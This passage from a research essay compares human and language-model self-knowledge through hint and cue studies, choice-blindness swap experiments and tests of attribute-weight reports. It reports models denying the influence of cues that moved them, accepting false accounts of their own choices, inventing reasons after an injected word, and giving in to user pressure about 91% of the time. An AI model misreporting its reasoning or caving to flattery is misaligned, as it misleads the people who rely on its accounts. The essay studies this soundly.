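| GPT-5.2, saving lives | With the cue | 900 | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | With the cue | 900 | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, saving lives | Against the cue | 100 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, saving lives | With the cue | 5,800 | 62.3% | 35.3% |
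| DeepSeek V3.2, stereotypes | With the cue | 4,500 | 50.1% | 47.0% |

In 78% of the 5,200 trials where the average choice moved against the cue, the model named the cue and denied that it had any effect. In one reply, GPT-5.2 correctly identified the cue, a remark that a helpful assistant would favor elderly people. It then wrote that the remark "did not affect my choice" and that it had chosen the other group because that saved seven lives instead of six.

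This closely resembles the shoppers' denial that position affected their choices. In both studies, a cue measurably shifted a group's choices, and most individual reports denied its influence. GPT-5.2 did better in one respect, since it identified the cue itself, while no shopper mentioned position until the interviewer brought it up. But its task was easier, because its cue was a sentence written to persuade and the question prompted it to look for one.

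The 78% is not an error rate because, as with the shoppers, comparing groups of choices doesn't show which ones were influenced. Blandfort and colleagues compared whole sets of trials to establish that a cue had backfired, then counted the replies from all the trials they had sampled from that set, including any in which the cue had changed nothing. In the example with the old and the young, the cue raised the share choosing the young from 57% to 70%, so it need only have changed 13 choices in 100. A model with perfect self-knowledge could then truthfully deny an effect in the other 87. GPT-5.2 denied one 83% of the time on these questions, so the reply about seven lives and six may well have been true. The cue may have changed more than 13 choices if it pushed some each way, and other cues may have had larger effects.

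On the stereotype questions, GPT-5.2 reported an effect in 79.1% of trials when its choices had moved with the cue and 24.6% when they had moved against it. This difference is harder to explain away, because a cue that drives a model away from an option influences it just as much as one that attracts it. An outside observer who saw only the cue and the choice would probably make the same mistake, by assuming that cues work in the direction they point. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that reports are based on what seems plausible.

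The difference is only suggestive, because larger shifts in the trials that followed the cue would also justify more admissions, and it was much smaller on the life-saving questions. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, usually stating that the cue had pushed it the other way, but all 100 of its trials used a single combination of groups and cue. The 78% is therefore almost entirely a result about GPT-5.2. The researchers checked the model that sorted the replies, but only informally and on pilot data.

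### Cues that made no difference

Rerunning a model can also show when a cue made no difference to a particular answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran each question ten times with a hint and ten times without. They collected 150 cases in which the hint had made a large difference and 150 in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. In each case, they showed the model its answer and asked whether removing the hint would change it.

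Some hints were a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others were cues attached to exam questions. The researchers put the same question to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript and so served as an outside observer. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, which should be 100% when the hint mattered and 0% when it didn't.

| Who answered | About whose answers | Opinion hints: mattered / didn't | Exam hints: mattered / didn't |
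|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Its own | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B's | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Its own | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-397B's | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

The smaller Qwen model almost always answered yes, and the larger one almost always answered no. A test that used only influential hints, like the standard one, would have given the smaller model a nearly perfect score and the larger one a terrible score. Neither could tell the two kinds of opinion hint apart at all, so both were at the baseline of 50% correct there. Opus got about 78% right for the smaller model and 65% for the larger. (On the exam questions Opus had some help, because the hints that made no difference were more likely to point to the correct answer.)

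Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to predict how other changes to a prompt would affect their answers. The training data included no hints of these kinds, but the training still made the smaller model's reports much more accurate. It answered yes for 82% of the opinion hints that had mattered and 9% of those that hadn't, a better result than Opus's.

That doesn't require privileged access. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on questions as varied as theirs.

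### Explanations that help others predict

A model can fail to mention a planted cue and still give a useful account of how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next.

Suppose a model reads a patient's description, judges that he has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers pick a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. A separate predictor model sees the first patient, the first answer and the second patient, and guesses what the original model will conclude about the second. It then guesses again with the explanation in front of it. The gain score is

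gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it (invented figures), the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. All 18 had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Models answer inconsistently, which made some of the remaining errors unavoidable, but only some. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved a gain of 35.6%, while a perfect predictor could have reached at most 77.8%.

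These results are compatible with the poor results on hints. The explanations concerned plausible reasons for a diagnosis, such as chest pain and blood pressure, and people also report plausible influences better than odd ones. The average gain was lowest, at 6.0%, on moral dilemmas about whom to save, which resemble the choices in the audit by Blandfort and colleagues. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

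To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The drop is evidence of some self-knowledge, which for most of the models could come from access to their own chain of thought. The Gemma models, which had no chain of thought, showed the smallest advantage from using their own explanations. Most of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had only the question and the answer to work from.

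Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests depend on models being swayed by hints, which happens less and less with newer models. A test that keeps only the changed answers does run out of cases when hints stop working. That hasn't happened everywhere yet, since the medical models often followed a wrong hint.

### The missing human test

None of these studies gave the same hints to people. The closest human result is probably Maier's, in which slightly less than a third of people mentioned the swinging cord that had helped them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints at a similar rate, 25%, but under different conditions. Maier disguised his hint as an accident and questioned people persistently, while the model was given a written hint and wasn't asked what had influenced it.

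A fair comparison would give people and models the same exam questions with the same professor's opinion, include cases where the opinion made no difference, and ask both whether it had affected their answers. People's reports would be harder to score, because researchers would again have to compare groups and couldn't tell which individuals were wrong.

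## Do people and models notice when their choice has been swapped?

The stockings study showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers were wrong about its influence. In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by using sleight of hand. They asked people to choose between two options, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had picked it. Because the researchers knew what each person had chosen, they could check each explanation separately.

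*Choice blindness* means failing to notice that a rejected option has been presented as one's own choice. The results surprised people because noticing a swap seems to take much less self-knowledge than explaining a choice.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three pairs, he secretly slid over a photograph of the rejected face instead. The person picked up the photograph about two seconds after the faces had disappeared from view and explained the choice.

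The researchers dropped two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. People gave some sign of noticing 46 of them, or 13%, at the time. Even when people had unlimited time to choose between two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

The researchers then looked for detections they had missed. They asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and invited anyone who claimed to have noticed something to pick out the swapped photographs. They gave credit even to people who also picked out unswapped ones. The total detection rate was still no more than 26%. Before revealing the trick, they had described it as a hypothetical experiment to the people who seemed to have noticed nothing. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

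Each person explained three swapped choices and three ordinary ones. Raters who didn't know which were which scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ between the two kinds. Explanations of swapped choices were also no shorter and no more often empty. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of explanations.

Some explanations could only be about the swapped-in face, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others could only be about the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped-in photograph. So at least some people who missed the swap still remembered something about the face they had chosen.

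Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people's explanations of their real choices are invented too, since they look the same as explanations of swapped choices. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because people have only so many things to say about a stranger's face, so a remembered reason and an invented one may well sound alike. The similarity is good evidence that a confident, detailed explanation can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often explanations of real choices are wrong.

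### Moral and political opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the Lund researchers next tested moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), they asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. Participants then read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. Before they did, a paper slip had come off the questionnaire and stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed two of the three statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be allowed to.

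People immediately corrected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed opinions on current issues, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31% even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

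Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed voters' answers to political questions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. While a voter filled in a questionnaire on 12 issues that divided the left and the right, the experimenter filled in a second copy that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the first. He altered 6.8 answers per voter on average and asked voters to explain about four of them. The 113 voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% of the voters accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

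Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group with unaltered answers. It is unclear how general this effect is. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. It also found that people were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they didn't point out the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. In a 2018 Swedish study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, attitude changes were still measurable a week later, and were larger among people who had given reasons for the altered answer than among those who had only acknowledged it.

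### Are the reasons confabulated?

These changes in attitude complicate the usual view that the explanations are confabulation. A shopper who explains why she chose her stockings at least knows which pair she chose. The man praising the dark hair might be wrong about which woman he chose, but he might also have come to prefer the dark-haired woman because he believed he had chosen her. If so, he is now giving his real reasons for preferring her. The philosopher Dominic Lopes defends this interpretation.

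There are decent arguments for this interpretation. We normally believe people who sincerely state a preference and can defend it, and their having preferred something else a minute earlier is little reason to doubt them. If the new preference also guides what they do later, it looks less like a momentary slip. The interpretation is most plausible for the moral survey, in which the experimenter asked whether the person *did* agree with the reversed statement. Someone who said yes and argued for the statement may have been accurately reporting an opinion she had just acquired.

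Even if the man has changed his mind, his explanation of his choice isn't accurate. He was asked why he chose the woman in the photograph, and he didn't choose her. If he believes his answer, it fits the definition of confabulation, because it claims to describe a decision that never took place. But on this argument he may be quite right about what he prefers now, even though he hasn't noticed that the preference is new.

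### People who notice and keep quiet

The rates so far are based on what people said, but a person may notice a swap without mentioning it. To test this, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped the choice in eight of 30 trials. The wrong photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. The person then had to explain the choice. Afterwards, the researchers explained the manipulation, gave people a sheet showing every pair, and asked them to identify the swapped ones.

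People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. On the sheet, they also identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly marked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils widened when the wrong photograph appeared, and the researchers found no difference in this response between reported and unreported swaps.

Ten people never mentioned the swaps during the trials. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. If they knew they hadn't chosen that photograph, their reasons weren't sincere, and so weren't confabulation in the human sense.

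The sheet may have let some people work out that their choices had been swapped even if they hadn't noticed at the time. It showed both photographs in each pair, so a person might remember explaining one and see that she liked the other better. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changed selections before the researchers revealed anything, so this can't account for most of the result.

The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, as in 2005. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but on the sheet they identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly marked about 9% of the other pairs. Even so, their pupils widened for swaps they didn't report either time. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed, while an earlier team that saw similar dilation attributed it to mental effort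 without awareness. We can't tell which explanation is right from pupil size alone, because it doesn't show what surprised a person or whether she knew she was surprised.

Researchers in other experiments also found more detections by asking again. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 12 of 32 people in Singapore reported at least one swapped face at the time, and another 12 did so when the researchers later asked whether there had been any problems. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* altered the identifications of 119 people acting as eyewitnesses. The table compares its results with those of the experiments above.

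| What the researchers swapped | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by card trick | 13% | 26% at most |
| Eyewitness identifications | 18.9% | 60.9% |
| Answers about moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Answers about current moral issues | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Colour photographs, on a computer | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Black-and-white faces, on a computer | 59.8% | 71.7% |

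Detection rates vary partly because the number of swaps differs. People who have caught one swap start watching for more, so eight swaps produce a higher rate than three. On the first swap in the colour experiment, 10 of the 41 people spoke up, although 31 identified it later.

How readily people speak up also depends on whom they would be correcting. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computerised face experiment with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. On the next swap, 44% of people with the incompetent experimenter clicked a button to say they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those with the competent one. By the last swap, the figures were 30% and 15%, a difference that could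 have been due to chance.

In two further experiments, gossip in a waiting room or the wording of a welcome message made the researchers seem more or less competent. People who expected incompetence again reported more swaps, but only at the first opportunity. They also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened (2.9% of ordinary trials compared with 0.4% in one experiment, and 3.9% compared with 2.4% in the other). This suggests that doubts about the experimenter made people more willing to complain, but not necessarily better at remembering their choices.

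So the 13% figure is how often trusting people contradict an experimenter. They probably notice more swaps than that, though it's hard to say how many more. Grassi and colleagues warn that their results may not fully carry over to card tricks, where a person would have to accuse someone of cheating or doubt her own eyes. But people in the 2005 interviews had several chances to say they had noticed, and most still didn't.

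### Testing people and models with the same material

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran related tests on people and language models, using material from a dataset for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people say which of two AI responses is better, and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these comparisons, the annotator was asked to justify her choice, but the page showed the response she had rejected under a heading that identified it as her selection. The response she had actually chosen was no longer on the screen. The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

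That doesn't mean they confabulated the other 91%. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content, and then checked the results by hand:

- 42 (21%) drew on the response on the page, so the annotator had adopted the wrong choice.
- 69 (34.5%) drew on the response the annotator had really chosen.
- 71 (35.5%) were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it".

One annotator had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, she called the response she had rejected "specific and accurate", though it said that Lucifer was a planet. But justifications based on the original choice were more common than ones like hers. Some of the annotators who wrote these may have noticed the swap and said nothing, while others may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine people who had not objected during the task described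 the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu argues that if annotators notice a swap but don't mention it, this makes no difference to a company that collects only their choices. It matters a lot for judging self-knowledge, because someone who notices a swap and keeps quiet still knows what she chose.

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to each of fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For each pair, the model said which response was better and gave its reasons. The next message congratulated it on preferring the *other* response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false account in 1.5% of trials or fewer, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it for directly addressing the request after the false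 account.

In another version, the model's first reply contained only the label of its choice, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four models, most strikingly from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. It fell in one model, and six models still caught nearly every false account. (The paper's abstract mentions a surge to over 50% without saying that most of the models showed nothing of the kind.)

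Wu concludes that some models had been checking the false account against their written reasons rather than monitoring themselves. That is plausible for the four whose acceptance of it rose. But the one-letter label was still in the conversation, so the six that caught the falsehood could also have done so without monitoring themselves, by reading the label. The four that failed may have treated the label as weaker evidence than a user's confident statement.

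Social pressure had a much larger effect. The message described the model's choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This is a bad trait in a judge, but it isn't an inaccurate self-report, because a model that switches has said nothing false about what it chose before. As Wu points out, many of these models had just shown that they could correct a calm misstatement of their choice, so they gave in despite having access to it.

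In a third experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect training. He reversed a random share of the labels used to train two small reward models, which learn to score responses from people's choices. Reversing about 16% of the labels in one model and 33% in the other halved the average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses. The standard measure of accuracy showed little of this damage, falling by only 2.5 percentage points in the more fragile model when 20% of the labels were wrong. But the annotators' missed swaps aren't wrong labels, because each annotator had recorded her choice before the swap. They may instead be a sign that some of the choices were close to arbitrary.

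### Remembering and rereading

Nine models caught at least 98.5% of the false accounts, while people caught 9% of the swaps. The comparison is unfair because the people had to remember their choice, whereas a model's earlier answer was still in the conversation, usually with a paragraph of reasons. An annotator with a written copy of her decision in front of her would presumably have caught almost every swap too.

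Wu's two tests also differed in that the annotators saw a false record of their choice, whereas the models had a true record and a user who contradicted it. A model test closer to the card trick would change the record itself.

Developers can write part of a model's reply themselves, and the conversation then continues as if the model had written it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey used this method to give a Claude model's answer as a word unrelated to the request, such as "bread". In the next message, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

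That reply alone doesn't require self-knowledge, since an outside observer reading the conversation would also find "bread" out of place. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, this time changing the model's internal calculations. While the model processed the text before the inserted word, he added a pattern of numbers that represents the idea of bread. The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

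The visible conversation was identical both times, so rereading the words can't explain why the answers changed. The model must have drawn on something it had computed earlier, much as a person might check a photograph against her memory of choosing it. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than anything in Wu's tests, but it isn't conclusive. A model with the concept of bread added to its calculations may just find the word "bread" less odd, and tests that inject concepts this way need careful controls. The made-up reasons also show that the check is easy to fool.

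### What a missed swap measures

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* points out that a person can catch a swap only if she knows and remembers what she chose. She must then compare that memory with what is in front of her and decide that the mismatch is worth mentioning. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people caught 40.5% of 264 altered ratings, and poor memory was not enough to explain the misses.

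People also sometimes reject the option they chose. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between faces on a screen by moving a mouse cursor. When the researchers swapped the faces without moving the cursor off course, people accepted the wrong face in 77% of trials. When the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong location and showed the face there, they accepted it in only 27%. When the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong location but showed the face they had wanted, they rejected it in 59% of trials and were very confident that they preferred the other one.

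These people were apparently judging whether the outcome was theirs partly by whether the movement had felt right. That is usually a sensible way to do it, since hands rarely end up somewhere unintended. It has little to do with knowing why one face was more attractive than another. (When people met the same pairs again after an ordinary swap, Vogel and colleagues found no clear shift away from the face they had first chosen, which counts a little against the idea that they had changed their minds.)

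Choice blindness experiments therefore measure memory for a choice, monitoring of its outcome, and willingness to speak up. They can't test knowledge of why the choice was made, because the swap happens afterward and leaves the causes unchanged. Someone with a perfect memory would catch every swap, but could still deny that the position of the stockings had influenced her. A person might also miss every swap and still know that she tends to prefer dark hair. Similarly, a model may correctly say that it chose Response B without having any information about whether it did so because B was longer.

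## How accurately can people and models say how much each factor weighed?

Researchers can tell that length affected a person's or model's choices if, over a few hundred choices, longer responses keep winning when nothing else favours them. They can't tell this from a single choice of Response B. With enough choices by the same person or model, they can estimate each *attribute weight*, which is how strongly one feature of the options affects the choice. They can then ask the person or model for the weights and compare the answers with the estimates. People have done far better at this than the stockings study would suggest. Some language models have also done well, although their scores are harder to compare with people's than they look.

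### From choices to weights

Suppose a man is choosing between rental homes that differ in size, natural light and traffic noise, each scored from 0 to 1. The standard model multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

value of a home = (size × its weight) + (light × its weight) + (noise × its weight)

Let his weights be 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, so that he mostly wants space, likes light and slightly dislikes noise. Home A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.54 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.55. Home B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.47. He should prefer A, but people aren't perfectly consistent, so the model converts the difference into a probability:

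probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

The number k stands for his consistency. If it is 10, he takes A about 69% of the time.

In a real study, the researchers know the choices and want the weights. *Logistic regression* finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If the man keeps taking larger homes even when they are dark and noisy, size must have a large weight. The method needs a lot of choices, and the attributes have to vary independently. (If every large home were also bright, no number of choices could separate the two.)

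If the man says that his weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0, their correlation with the fitted weights is about 0.97. Subtracting each list's average from its entries turns the fitted weights into 0.33, 0.03 and −0.37, and the reported ones into 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.18. The correlation is 0.18 divided by 0.186, the square root of the product of the two sums of squares.

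That score is very high for someone who denied a small but real influence. It is also fairly easy to get by luck with only three attributes, since ranking them at random would give the right order one time in six. Correlation also ignores scale, so an answer of 50, 40 and 0 would have scored the same.

### The older studies and their shared assumption

By the 1960s, psychologists were testing how accurately people could say how much each factor weighed in their judgments. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes how people judged a series of cases, often more than 100, and then said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. The researchers compared these answers with weights from a linear regression. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimated their reliance on minor factors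 and underestimated their reliance on the few that dominated.

In another kind of test, people try to recognise their own policy instead of giving each factor a number. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their behaviour. This is hard to interpret, because the result would be the same whether doctors could recognise both policies or neither.

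Morris and colleagues object that researchers in the older work on choices assumed everyone adds up weighted factors, when people often take shortcuts. Suppose a woman counts the features on which each home is better. Home A is slightly brighter and slightly quieter, and home B is twice the size, so she takes A. A regression based on adding up the amounts will give size a low weight. If she then truthfully reports that all three features counted equally, the researchers will score her as wrong. Such errors tend to cancel out over many varied choices, so they can't explain every poor result, but they do make the older scores lower than people deserved.

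*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes a self-insight test as a comparison between two reconstructions of how a person judges, one that the researcher infers from the person's judgments and one that the person gives in words. A mismatch can come from a mistake in either.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this. They recruited online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. Each participant chose between two hypothetical rental homes 100 times. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute,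 from not at all to completely.

One version gave everyone the same homes, and another generated new ones for each person. A third used real films, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. People in that version had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

The researchers then fitted six possible methods of choosing to each person's choices. One was the full weighing described above. The other five came from combining three shortcuts:

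- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noticing which option is better on an attribute, but not by how much

Full weighing was the best fit for only 40% of people, which supports the objection to the older studies. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers with known weights, it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

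| | Homes, same for everyone | Homes, new for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Correctly reported their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations excludes people who used only one attribute, because they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. About half of the people choosing homes were in this group, but the scores fall only slightly without them. People might also do well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so the researchers looked separately at the three that had counted most. Accuracy falls further on this measure, especially for films, but most of it remains.

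People were less accurate about their method. To report it correctly, a person had to be right about all three shortcuts, and fewer than half were. Picking one of the six methods at random would be correct 17% of the time, but that baseline is rather low because some methods were much more common than others and a sensible guesser would favour those.

### Paid observers and surprised experts

To test for privileged access, Morris and colleagues recruited outside observers and matched each one with an earlier participant. The observer went through all 100 of that participant's choices, clicking on the option the participant had taken, and then answered the same questions about how the participant had chosen. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the original participants had not.

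The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Their mean correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to get the whole method right. This differs from the 1977 result, in which observers did as well as the people they were judging.

The observers reached 0.63, so much of the choosers' 0.80 was available to a stranger. The remaining advantage could come from introspection or from ordinary knowledge about oneself. A woman who has known for years that she hates small homes can report a large weight for size without remembering anything about how she made these choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that such self-knowledge explains the whole advantage, because observers who resembled their chooser in background were no more accurate than others, and people with more experience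 of choosing homes or films didn't report their weights better. Neither finding rules it out, since people of the same age and race can have quite different tastes in homes.

A better test, which Morris and colleagues propose but did not run, would be to shift people's weights in a way nobody would predict, perhaps with subtle visual cues in the table, and then see whether their reports shift too. Researchers can do something very similar to a language model by retraining it.

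The results surprised the profession. The researchers described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of it and asked them to predict the mean correlation. The average prediction was 0.44. Three of the 147 predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. (The experts' average prediction for the method of choosing was 36%, which was almost exactly right.)

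### How far 0.80 can be trusted

Individual accuracy varied widely around the average of 0.80, from perfect to worse than chance. Some of that variation is noise, because a correlation across nine attributes has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Differences in the method people used, the quality of the fit and their understanding of the questions explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy about weights. How introspective people said they were did not reliably predict their accuracy, and neither did reasoning ability, performance on an attention test or any of the other traits the researchers measured.

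The test also made accurate self-report easier in several ways, most of which Morris and colleagues acknowledge. It presented homes as tables of nine ratings, which people choosing a real home don't get. Making 100 similar low-stakes choices in a row may push people towards simple rules that are easy to describe. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension questions or admitted to paying little attention, and the instructions had told everyone to watch how they chose. The table named every attribute under study, so participants didn't have to notice for themselves that something like position mattered. They also had no reason to hide the truth, as people might if the options were job applicants of different races.

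On the other hand, the fitted models can't capture everything people do, such as accepting a small home only if it has a garden. Any misfit makes accurate reports look inaccurate, so Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. That is right for the homes and films they used, but we can't infer from it how people would score on choices less convenient to study.

### Lower scores from shorter tests

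Cash and Oppenheimer got lower scores with a quicker test. They had 239 people make 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and repeat the task a day or two later. People then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much each had counted. These reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second. In another experiment, 825 people chose homes, jobs, colleges or dating partners, and the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. For songs, the average was 0.39.

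Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, who always chose as their stated weights implied, and analyzed their choices the same way. These simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices aren't enough to estimate six weights accurately. Simulated people who chose at random scored about zero. The real people scored much closer to the first group than to the second.

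The reported weights were also nearly as good as the fitted ones at predicting what people did on another day. Weights that people reported in one session predicted about 81% of their choices in the other, compared with about 83% for the fitted weights, where guessing would get 33%. (The predictions also used each person's fitted order of preference *within* each attribute, such as whether she liked larger or smaller homes. Even equal weights might therefore have predicted quite well.)

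Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of statistic. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, a poster about the first experiment (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2023), reported correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. But weights that must add up to 100% can't vary independently, since ten more points for the commute means ten fewer for the other factors. The published paper therefore transformed the weights before comparing them, which lowered the correlations by more than 0.1 even though the participants' self-knowledge was the same.

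Other studies reach more pessimistic conclusions. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, ran four experiments on choosing schools and concluded that people did not know how much weight they had placed on each attribute. That seems too strong, because their own later simulations show that even perfect self-knowledge can score low on this type of test. Farber (2026), in *What You Bring to the Table*, studied food choices by 471 people and found that only 12.9% named the attribute that their choices implied was most important, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine attributes. But this is an undergraduate thesis that estimated nine weights from 27 choices. Morris and colleagues, who also had nine attributes, used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed about that many.

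### Giving a model random weights

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues used *fine-tuning* (further training on selected examples) to give two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They then asked the models about those preferences.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always looking for a condo. Every choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, a computer gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices and never included the weights in the training examples.

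The test had three steps.

1. The model made 50 new choices for each character, each in a fresh conversation, and the researchers fitted weights to them. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.
2. In other fresh conversations, the model saw two options and reported how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without saying which option it would choose. The researchers averaged ten such reports per character.
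3. The researchers compared the reports with the fitted weights, which describe what the model really did, and not with the weights it was supposed to have learned.

The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

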